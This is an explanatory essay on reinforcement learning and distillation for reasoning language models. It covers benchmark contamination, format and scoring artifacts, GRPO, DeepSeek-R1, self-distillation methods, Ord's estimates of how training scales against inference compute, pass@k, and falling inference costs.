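A model can improve on a test for reasons unrelated to the loop. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* reports that its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Without the random-reward run, the researchers might naturally have credited all 29.1 points to learning from right answers.

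Random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Even for Qwen, the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. Researchers still disagree about why, but several of the proposed causes would distort other experiments too.

One problem is that test questions may have leaked into the training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed the rest word for word, or nearly so, for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems in pretraining, so training may have helped it recall memorised answers. Researchers can avoid this by using problems written after the model's pretraining ended.

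Models can also score higher by learning the answer format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the Qwen model without the template, the standard text developers wrap around a question. The untrained model then scored about as well as the trained one did with the template, so much of the apparent gain came from getting used to the template. In *REASONING GYM*, a correct answer earns a reward of 1.0 and the right format earns another 0.2. Rewards rise sharply early in training as models learn the format, which could be mistaken for a jump in reasoning ability.

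Scoring programs add to the problem. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of the gain in untrained domains comes from answer format, describes the program that comes with Qwen2.5-Math. On multiple-choice questions, if the program doesn't find a letter from A to E where it expects one, it looks for a letter in the rest of the text. A stricter program would mark the same answer wrong. Under the stricter program, a model that learned in mathematics training to put its answer in the expected place could score higher in law without knowing any more law.

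Larger or better pretraining is harder to rule out. A company's new model often has both more pretraining and more reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the old one can't show which helped. Researchers need to start from the same pretrained model each time. Even then, the result may depend on that starting point. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two starting models on the same answers and random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The paper suggests that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour a model was already capable of.

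Unequal spending can make a general method look special to one domain, or a specialized method look general. If a company spends ten times as much on training for programming as for law, faster progress in programming doesn't show that the method suits law less well. Unequal processing power also makes AlphaZero's chess win over Stockfish harder to interpret. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, and that this advantage might have added 240 Elo points to Stockfish, enough to erase its deficit. The estimate is rough because the two programs ran on very different chips.

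Finally, selective reporting can make a narrow method look general. Suppose a method does nothing outside mathematics, but each test in another domain has a 5% chance of showing a gain by luck. A laboratory that tries 20 domains has a 64% chance of finding at least one such gain (1 − 0.95^20). If it publishes only that one, readers won't know about the 19 failures. The laboratory can prevent this by announcing the full list of domains before it starts.

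### How much should one result change the odds?

Bayes' rule is one way to weigh such results. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how likely the result would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. The numbers below are illustrative.

Start with a 20% probability for skill transfer and 40% for each of the others. A model trained only on mathematics then improves on a test of legal reasoning. Suppose this result has an 80% chance of occurring under skill transfer, and a 20% chance under either of the other hypotheses, because of leaked questions, answer format or luck. The products are

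- skill transfer: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- recipe transfer only: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- closed domains only: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

They add up to 0.32, so the probability of skill transfer rises to 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%, and the others fall to 25% each. If a careless experiment raised the chance of a misleading gain from 20% to 50%, the probability of skill transfer would rise only to 29%. If the model had shown no improvement in the careful experiment, it would have fallen to 6%, which is why unpublished failures matter so much.

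Now suppose the same model also improves on tests of medicine and accounting. These gains add little evidence for skill transfer, because a model that improved in law only by learning where to put its answer would probably improve in medicine and accounting for the same reason. Once the first gain has appeared, each further gain might have a 95% chance under skill transfer and a 90% chance under the other hypotheses, so two more gains hardly change the probability of skill transfer. Applying the likelihoods from the law result twice more would put that probability at 94%, which is too high.

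| | Before | After one result | After three, treated as independent | After three from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill transfer | 20% | 50% | 94% | 53% |
| Recipe transfer only | 40% | 25% | 3% | 24% |
| Closed domains only | 40% | 25% | 3% | 24% |

None of these results distinguishes recipe transfer from the closed-domain hypothesis, because the gains were equally likely under both. A different experiment could distinguish them. Suppose that, after the first result, developers train a model on insurance claims with an imperfect checker, and the model keeps improving at a fixed budget. If this outcome has a 70% chance under skill transfer or recipe transfer and a 10% chance under the closed-domain hypothesis, the probability of the closed-domain hypothesis drops from 25% to about 5%.

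Repeating the law experiment in a second laboratory would also provide more information than testing the original model a third time, especially if the second laboratory used a model with different pretraining. Even ten laboratories could have made the same mistake if they all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

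## Are language models trained in the same way?

Language models are trained in partly the same way. Those that learn to reason train on their own attempts, with a checker to separate right answers from wrong ones, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. But AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play better even without search, whereas reasoning models mostly learn to write longer and better reasoning before they answer. They still need that reasoning after training, and users pay for it with every question.

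### Sixteen attempts at each question

The standard method is reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early large example in detail. The company DeepSeek had a pretrained model write out its reasoning and then an answer, without first training it on worked solutions. A program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code against tests.

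The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each training step covered 32 questions, or 512 attempts, so the 10,400 steps came to about 5.3 million attempts, close to the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each, up from 15.6% before training.

DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. Attempt i gets an "advantage" of

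A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

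| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

The model learns nothing from a question it always fails or always solves. Training strongly reinforces a lone success, which helps on hard questions, but it penalizes a lone failure on an easy question just as strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation for this reason. But rare successes on hard questions, which may be the most useful thing the model can learn from, would then count for less.

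GRPO also limits how much the model can change at once. Once an update has changed the probability of an attempt by more than a set factor, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. A penalty also grows as the model differs more from a recent copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

### What replaces each part of AlphaZero

| | AlphaZero | Reasoning model trained with GRPO |
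|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random network | Pretrained language model |
| Source of problems | Games against itself | Questions with known answers or tests |
| Extra computation | Tree search before each move | Long written reasoning, and several attempts |
| Checker | Final result of the game | Comparison with the known answer, or software tests |
| Training target | The search's preferences at every move | One score for the whole attempt |
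| Result of training | Better moves without search | Better answers after long reasoning |

A language model can search to some extent by writing out its reasoning. It can try an approach, find a mistake and go back, all in one stretch of text. During training, R1-Zero suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. But unlike in tree search, nothing outside the model tracks which branches it has tried or forces it to return to a neglected one.

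The feedback is much coarser than AlphaZero's, which gives a separate target for every move. In GRPO, according to the textbook, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a 10,000-token solution follows a wrong approach for 3,000 tokens before reaching the right answer, training reinforces those tokens along with the rest.

GRPO also has no counterpart to v, AlphaGo Zero's estimate of who is winning. The group's average reward partly replaces it as the standard for judging each attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a separate network for such estimates would usually be about as large as the main model, and that it is hard to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right.

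A random network would almost never write a correct solution, so this method depends on pretraining. In DeepSeek's early trials, two models with 7 billion and 16 billion adjustable values did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while larger models improved a great deal. The company's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning habits before reinforcement learning began.

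### Learning to reason at length

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. It was rewarded for correct answers and the required format and wasn't penalized for length, and longer reasoning often led to correct answers. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Part of this change came from letting the model write more, but it would have looked like a sudden advance if a company had reported only the scores.

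DeepSeek tested the finished model, R1, on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. It solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not reason at length, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

The extra tokens helped only because R1 had learned to use them. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o used more tokens in total than R1, but its score barely improved. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. GPT-4o produced each answer independently, so it couldn't correct an error from one attempt in another.

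This kind of training does distil something, since the model needs fewer attempts to find a right answer, but each attempt may now be ten times as long. Judged by the fixed-budget test, a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could come mostly from better amplification, with little improvement in what the model can answer immediately.

Some of the added length is waste. *OR Else* (2026) describes a bias in GRPO that can favour longer responses, and a corrected version of GRPO that uses tokens more efficiently. DeepSeek also found that R1 sometimes reasoned far too long about simple questions.

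### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried to follow AlphaZero more closely in an experiment that *DeepSeek-R1* reports as unsuccessful. The language model divided its answers into marked steps, and Monte Carlo tree search explored different ways to continue. A value model, trained beforehand, estimated which partial solutions were promising. DeepSeek trained both models on the answers the search found, then searched again with the retrained models.

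DeepSeek's search tree was too large, because a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, compared with at most 362 moves in a Go position, and a solution can run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, so its errors seriously harmed the search, and it was hard to train well enough to improve from round to round. Search with a value model could still improve answers when the language model was in use, but DeepSeek couldn't get the loop to keep improving the language model itself. The company warns that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

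Later researchers have reduced the problem by making each "move" larger. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search back into training with verifiable rewards and treats 256 tokens as one step. A solution of 16,384 tokens then has at most 64 steps, fewer than the number of moves in many games of Go. With steps of 512 or 1,024 tokens, the tree had too few branches and the search found correct solutions less often.

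Researchers now use tree search with language models both to improve individual answers and to produce solutions for training. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that tree search is most effective where a program can reliably check the finished answer. In mathematics and programming, studies often report gains of 10–40% over a single answer built by choosing the most probable token at each step.

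AlphaZero's training loop applies more directly where a simulator can replace a game's rules. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) uses it for a robot that has to move several objects. After every few rounds of simulated search, the researchers train one network to propose the actions that proved physically possible and another to estimate their chance of leading to success, then continue the search with the new networks. The robot's planner isn't a language model, but *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) looks for a form in which search results could be passed to one.

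### Copying long reasoning into smaller models

DeepSeek had more success with distillation in the industry's usual sense. It trained smaller open models on 800,000 examples generated by R1, without reinforcement learning. One of these models, with 32 billion adjustable values, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, the model scored only 47.0%. Training the small model on R1's examples worked much better than reinforcement learning and took less computing power.

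The students need less computation because they are smaller. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a student with 7 billion needs roughly a fifth of the computation per token, and it scored 55.5%. A student with 1.5 billion needs about 4% of the computation per token and scored 28.9%, still three times GPT-4o's score. The students learned to write out their reasoning as R1 does, so this jump in efficiency comes from using less computation per token rather than from skipping the reasoning.

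### From STaR's hints to a teacher with the solution

Researchers were training language models on their own successful reasoning before R1. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew inspiration from Expert Iteration for *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion adjustable values, about ten examples of reasoning and asked it to answer thousands of questions in the same style. They kept the reasoning that led to a right answer, trained the original model on it, and used the new model to start the next round.

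After 16 rounds of training with STaR, the model correctly answered 89.5% of addition problems with numbers of up to five digits. Before training, it got less than 1% right even with two-digit numbers. A version trained to give answers without reasoning reached 76.3%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the STaR-trained model scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

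STaR is a simpler method related to GRPO. Zelikman and colleagues show that training only on reasoning that reached the right answer approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO also learns from failures, by making them less likely. In both methods, faulty reasoning can earn a reward by luck. On a question with five choices, a blind guess is right one time in five, and the faulty reasoning behind it is then used for training.

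The loop stalled when only questions the model never got right were left. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. One question asked where you put grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct, so the model only had to explain why. The researchers removed the hint before training, as though the model had worked out the answer unaided.

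*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) develops this idea into on-policy self-distillation, or OPSD. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question and writes a solution, while the teacher also receives a verified solution. At each token of the student's text, the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

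Here the student learns from a full list of target probabilities at every step, as AlphaGo Zero's network did, whereas GRPO doesn't provide one. But the teacher's advantage comes from information the student lacks, while the advantage of AlphaGo Zero's search came from extra computation.

### A teacher that improves with its student

In the original OPSD, the teacher stays fixed at the model's starting point. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the University of California, Riverside, found that the fixed teacher was teaching the student to stop when it should have checked its work. The paper examined wrong solutions written by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion adjustable values. At the end of a wrong solution, the teacher gave stopping a probability of 94.5%, even though it had the right solution. Where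 the model had gone back to check its work, with a word such as "Wait", the teacher gave that word a probability of only 22.0%.

The method therefore updates the teacher after every training step, so the improved model becomes both the next student and the next teacher. The teacher also receives the first 512 tokens of a known solution, placed in the conversation as if the model had written them.

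The training measures the gap between teacher and student at each token as

Σ q log(q / p),

where q is the teacher's probability for a possible next token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the student has just reached a wrong answer. The teacher gives "Wait" 60% and stopping 40%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The gap is 0.6 × log(3) + 0.4 × log(0.5), or 0.38, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree. With the teacher's probabilities held constant, this pushes the student in exactly the same direction as the term −π·log p pushes AlphaGo Zero's network. Two other ways of measuring the gap gave worse results.

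More checking makes answers longer, so the researchers added a second kind of training. The model rewrites its own solution as briefly as it can, without access to the known solution. They keep the rewrite only if it is shorter, reaches the right answer and contains no phrases such as "Wait". In the main run, 71.75% of the rewrites passed, and these were on average 84% shorter than the originals.

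Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,717 mathematics problems and tested on 120 from four recent competition papers, giving 12 answers to each. Its optional "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, was switched off during training.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking off | 19.51% | 3,922 |
| GRPO | 20.28% | 3,705 |
| OPSD, fixed teacher | 30.35% | 6,009 |
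| OPSD, forced to write 16,384 tokens | 30.76% | 16,384 |
| New method, but with a fixed teacher | 41.04% | 8,723 |
| New method | 65.97% | 17,561 |
| Original, thinking on | 62.08% | 18,120 |

The controls are good evidence that updating the teacher helps. Forcing the OPSD model to write more barely improved performance, so length alone can't explain the result. Freezing the teacher lowered performance by about 25 percentage points. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because the GRPO run lasted only 200 steps, while R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400.

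The last row of the table shows that the original model already scored 62.08% with its thinking mode on. The trained model scored about 4 points higher than that and used 3% fewer tokens. Much of the 46-point headline gain may therefore come from the model learning to reason at length in a mode where it previously hadn't. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored only 26.88% after training, below the 36.88% it scored with thinking on.

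The 8-billion-parameter model also fails a strict fixed-budget test. When Yin and colleagues cut off its answers at about 8,000 tokens, it scored 28.54%, slightly less than the OPSD model under the same limit. When they inserted an instruction shortly before the limit telling it to continue reasoning, its score rose to 35.07%. The short rewrites reduced the length of normal answers by only 8%, and a model trained on them without the teacher's guidance scored just 2.36%.

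A test on Google's Gemma-4-12B is more encouraging. Accuracy rose from 56.18% to 63.61% while average response length stayed at about 8,500 tokens, so the model got better answers from the same amount of computation. However, the researchers picked the best of seven training stages, and accuracy had fallen to 61.46% by the last one.

All of these models soon stopped improving. Qwen3-8B peaked after 100 steps and a 14-billion-parameter version after 30. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score eventually fell to 1.53%, with nearly every answer running to the maximum length. The method also needs a known solution for every training problem, so the teacher can't help with problems that no one has solved, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search could find moves that no one had played.

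### Problems the model writes itself

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) trained small Gemma 4 models without known solutions, giving them only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model wrote a problem, its reasoning and an answer, and the teacher received that reasoning and answer in place of a verified solution. The teacher's settings were a running average of the student's, so it improved more gradually than Meta's teacher.

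The researchers had no outside checker, so they kept a problem only if the model reached the same answer when it solved the problem again and when it solved a reworded version. They also discarded problems that the student got right every time. As the student improved, the remaining problems became harder, a little like the way AlphaGo Zero's opponent kept getting stronger.

With thinking off, the smaller of two models improved from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It gained only 2.7 points when the teacher received the reasoning for a different problem on the same topic, so most of the benefit came from reasoning about the problem at hand. When the researchers removed the consistency checks and replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones, the model lost only 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 for a model trained to copy the same answers.

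Like Qwen3-8B, the same Gemma model already had most of this ability before training. With thinking on, it scored 69.9%, and training raised that only to 71.1%. Gains with thinking on were larger elsewhere, such as a rise from 72.7% to 80.9% on school mathematics problems. Sick and colleagues say their method can only amplify what a model already knows, and that an error it makes consistently will pass the checks.

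### Reasoning models as a source of training data

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in January 2025 that the main use of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was to produce training data for its successor rather than to answer customers' questions. Most discussion since its release a few months earlier had been about whether customers would pay for such long answers. Whenever o1 reaches a right answer, OpenAI can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains. That model starts with better intuition, solves harder problems, and supplies data for the one after it.

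The argument rests on the trade-off between training and search that Jones measured in Hex. More search helps at first, but the gains soon shrink, and further progress then requires a better model that searches in the right places. A company might therefore do best to keep its most expensive model private, use its computing power for further rounds of training, and sell a smaller model trained on the results. Outsiders would see only occasional releases, each much better or cheaper than the last, just as Go players saw AlphaGo Zero only after its training had finished.

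Gwern was inferring OpenAI's methods from outside, but DeepSeek has published methods that follow part of this pattern. The company used reasoning developed by R1-Zero to train other models, and R1 itself went through two stages of reinforcement learning with a round of training on selected answers in between. The later stages added little in mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 77.9% for R1-Zero, and did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese competition. The gain was much larger in competitive programming, where the rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029. DeepSeek also meant these stages to make the model's writing readable and its answers more helpful, so the results are weak evidence of how much repeated rounds can improve a model's abilities.

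Gwern's own caveat was that unless models showed real improvement in areas far from their training problems, this kind of training might produce only a one-time gain. Benchmark scores would jump and surprise everyone, and progress would then return to its usual pace.

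## How much of the gain from long reasoning can be made cheap?

Judging by prices, a good part of the gain can be made cheap. A newer model that matches an older one's best score usually costs a fraction as much. Developers have achieved this with shorter reasoning, smaller models and better hardware. They have been much less successful at getting models to skip the reasoning altogether.

A distillation loop also uses compute for training. In Hex, ten times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15. The published figures for language models are far less favourable.

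### Ord's exchange rate

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. One shows o1's score on AIME rising as OpenAI uses more computation for reinforcement learning, and another shows it rising as the finished model uses more computation for each answer. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale and cover roughly a hundredfold increase.

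A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, or about half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In general, matching an m-fold increase in inference compute takes about m² times as much training.

Later models roughly fit this rule. On OpenAI's combined chart for o1 and o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% as training increases 10,000-fold. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens, close to the predicted √10-fold saving. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of programming and science. This also fits the rule if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in training, which Ord had to infer.

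So ten times as much reinforcement learning cut the compute needed for each later answer to about a third, at the same score. This was a good trade while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Raising it from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% increased total training compute by only about 9%. But a chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10) for the same threefold saving per answer.

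Ord also compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model it was probably built from. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its gain came from reasoning for about 30 times as long.

A more speculative estimate looks at the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Ord assumes that such a step is worth 1,000 times as much inference, and therefore 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The exchange rate measured in Hex gives 225 instead of 1,000, which would cut the reinforcement learning figure to about 50,000. Even that is far more than a company in xAI's position could pay for.

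### At most one bit per attempt

Another essay by Ord, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), offers a reason reinforcement learning needs so much computation. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after every guess. Late in pretraining, it can predict much of the text, so each token gives it only about 3 bits of new information. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely.

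In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong checker, the model gets a single yes or no for a whole attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, that answer carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when the model succeeds half the time.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token, 10,000-token attempt | Bits per token, 1,000,000-token attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
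| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 0.00000047 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 0.00000008 |

A 10,000-token attempt provides at most one bit of information, which is at least 30,000 times less per token than late pretraining provides. Ord guesses that tasks that take a person an hour or two need around a million tokens, which would raise the ratio to at least three million. The result of a Go game also provides at most one bit, but AlphaGo Zero learned from its search at every move as well.

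These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Partial credit can convey more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a solution worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a blog comment.

A low rate of information does not by itself explain the shallow slope either. If the rate stayed constant, reinforcement learning would need a lot of computation from the start, but its returns would not fall off any faster. Attempts that get longer during training can flatten the curve. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as R1-Zero's roughly did, total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in computation allows only ten times as many steps.

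Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes an experiment that separates the computation needed to find a better strategy from the computation needed to learn it. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps. They then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original model by training the copy on its own attempts, with the trained model's probabilities as the target at every token. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation, because reinforcement learning had used most of its computation to search for the strategy.

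### Does the 10,000-fold figure still hold?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise during reinforcement learning. They found that the gain follows an S-shaped curve,

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, and C is the computation spent so far. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In one comparison, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the researchers' training recipe. At that value, a ninefold increase in computation around the midpoint takes a model from 10% to 90% of its possible gain, and the next ninefold increase adds less than 10% of that gain. A laboratory that saw only the middle of the curve could easily expect the score to keep climbing.

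The curve predicted scores well when the training recipe stayed the same. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, it closely matched the score at 100,000. But the ceiling moved when the researchers changed the recipe or the model. Increasing the token limit for each attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model beat the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

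The research group Epoch AI uses these results in its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI has doubled its own slope since o1, the 10,000-fold figure falls to 100-fold. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the original axes, and that it had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was such a small share of its costs.

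Studies from October 2026 give more reason for caution about any single rate. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the mix of training problems and the subject tested both affect how well a fitted curve predicts later training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every kind of reinforcement learning task.

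Ord's rate therefore describes OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5 reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for predicting models released in late 2026. Leading companies keep their training curves confidential, so outsiders can't measure a new rate. Ord's broader point has held up better. Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning, and that training enables models to solve new tasks largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs.

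### When the untrained model catches up

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. With a large k, pass@k shows roughly what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared how well models solved mathematics, programming and image-based problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems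 than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On one mathematics test, the untrained model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it wrote at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The untrained model was also likely to produce the solutions that the trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

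The curves can cross, for example, on a hypothetical test where half the problems are easy and half are hard. Before training, the model solves each easy problem in 40% of attempts and each hard one in 2%. Training raises the success rate on easy problems to 80% and lowers the rate on hard ones to 0.2%.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 40.1% |
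| 4 | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.5% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 51.6% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 70.1% |
| 4,096 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The trained model is the better choice for a customer who gets one answer, but it may be the worse starting point for the next round of a distillation loop. With 16 attempts at a hard problem, the chance of finding a right answer to learn from has dropped from 28% to 3%. The model can still solve the problem, as the last row shows, but right answers have become ten times rarer.

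Yue and colleagues also measured how far training had closed the gap between one attempt and many. They subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the untrained model's pass@256. The difference stayed above 40 percentage points for all six training algorithms they tried, so a single answer still lacked much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Distillation from a stronger model widened the range of solvable problems more. A student trained on R1's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k.

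In some later experiments, reinforcement learning also widened the range. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, which trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved. Pass@1 on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. On mathematics, pass@1024 mostly fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

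Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies behind the answers. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the original always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16 answers. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds, because a strategy that the original model uses in 1% of attempts has an 85% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Under the researchers' own theory, training can widen the range of strategies that appear just by making rare but valid ones more common.

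In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) targeted problems that the model failed in all or nearly all of 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these problems, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. A little outside help can evidently train a model to solve problems it almost always failed before, but AlphaGo Zero's training loop needed no such help.

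### What the same score costs now

In December 2024, the preview of o3 cost $27 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of visual puzzles, even in its cheaper mode. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 per puzzle. The expensive mode scored about 88%, at an estimated $3,000 to $4,500 per puzzle. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

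The Decoder reports that o4-mini, released in April 2025, reached a lower score of 21% at about five cents per puzzle, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle for a similar score. That is 220 times as much, but o1-pro was a premium product and may not have been the cheapest way to get that score.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoid this problem in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by tracking the models that offered the best score for their price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Prices for programming seemed to fall at a similar rate, though there was less data.

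To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download, because many companies compete to run these and their prices should stay close to cost. After also allowing for cheaper chips, they attributed about a threefold fall in price per year to better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly half of a tenfold fall or two thirds of a fivefold one. The threefold fall includes the effects of distillation, better training data and network designs that use only part of the model for each token. Nobody has published the data needed to separate these effects.

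An example from Epoch AI shows that shorter reasoning can lower costs even when each token becomes more expensive. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same score with about 5 million. The total cost fell only threefold, so the cost per token must have almost tripled.

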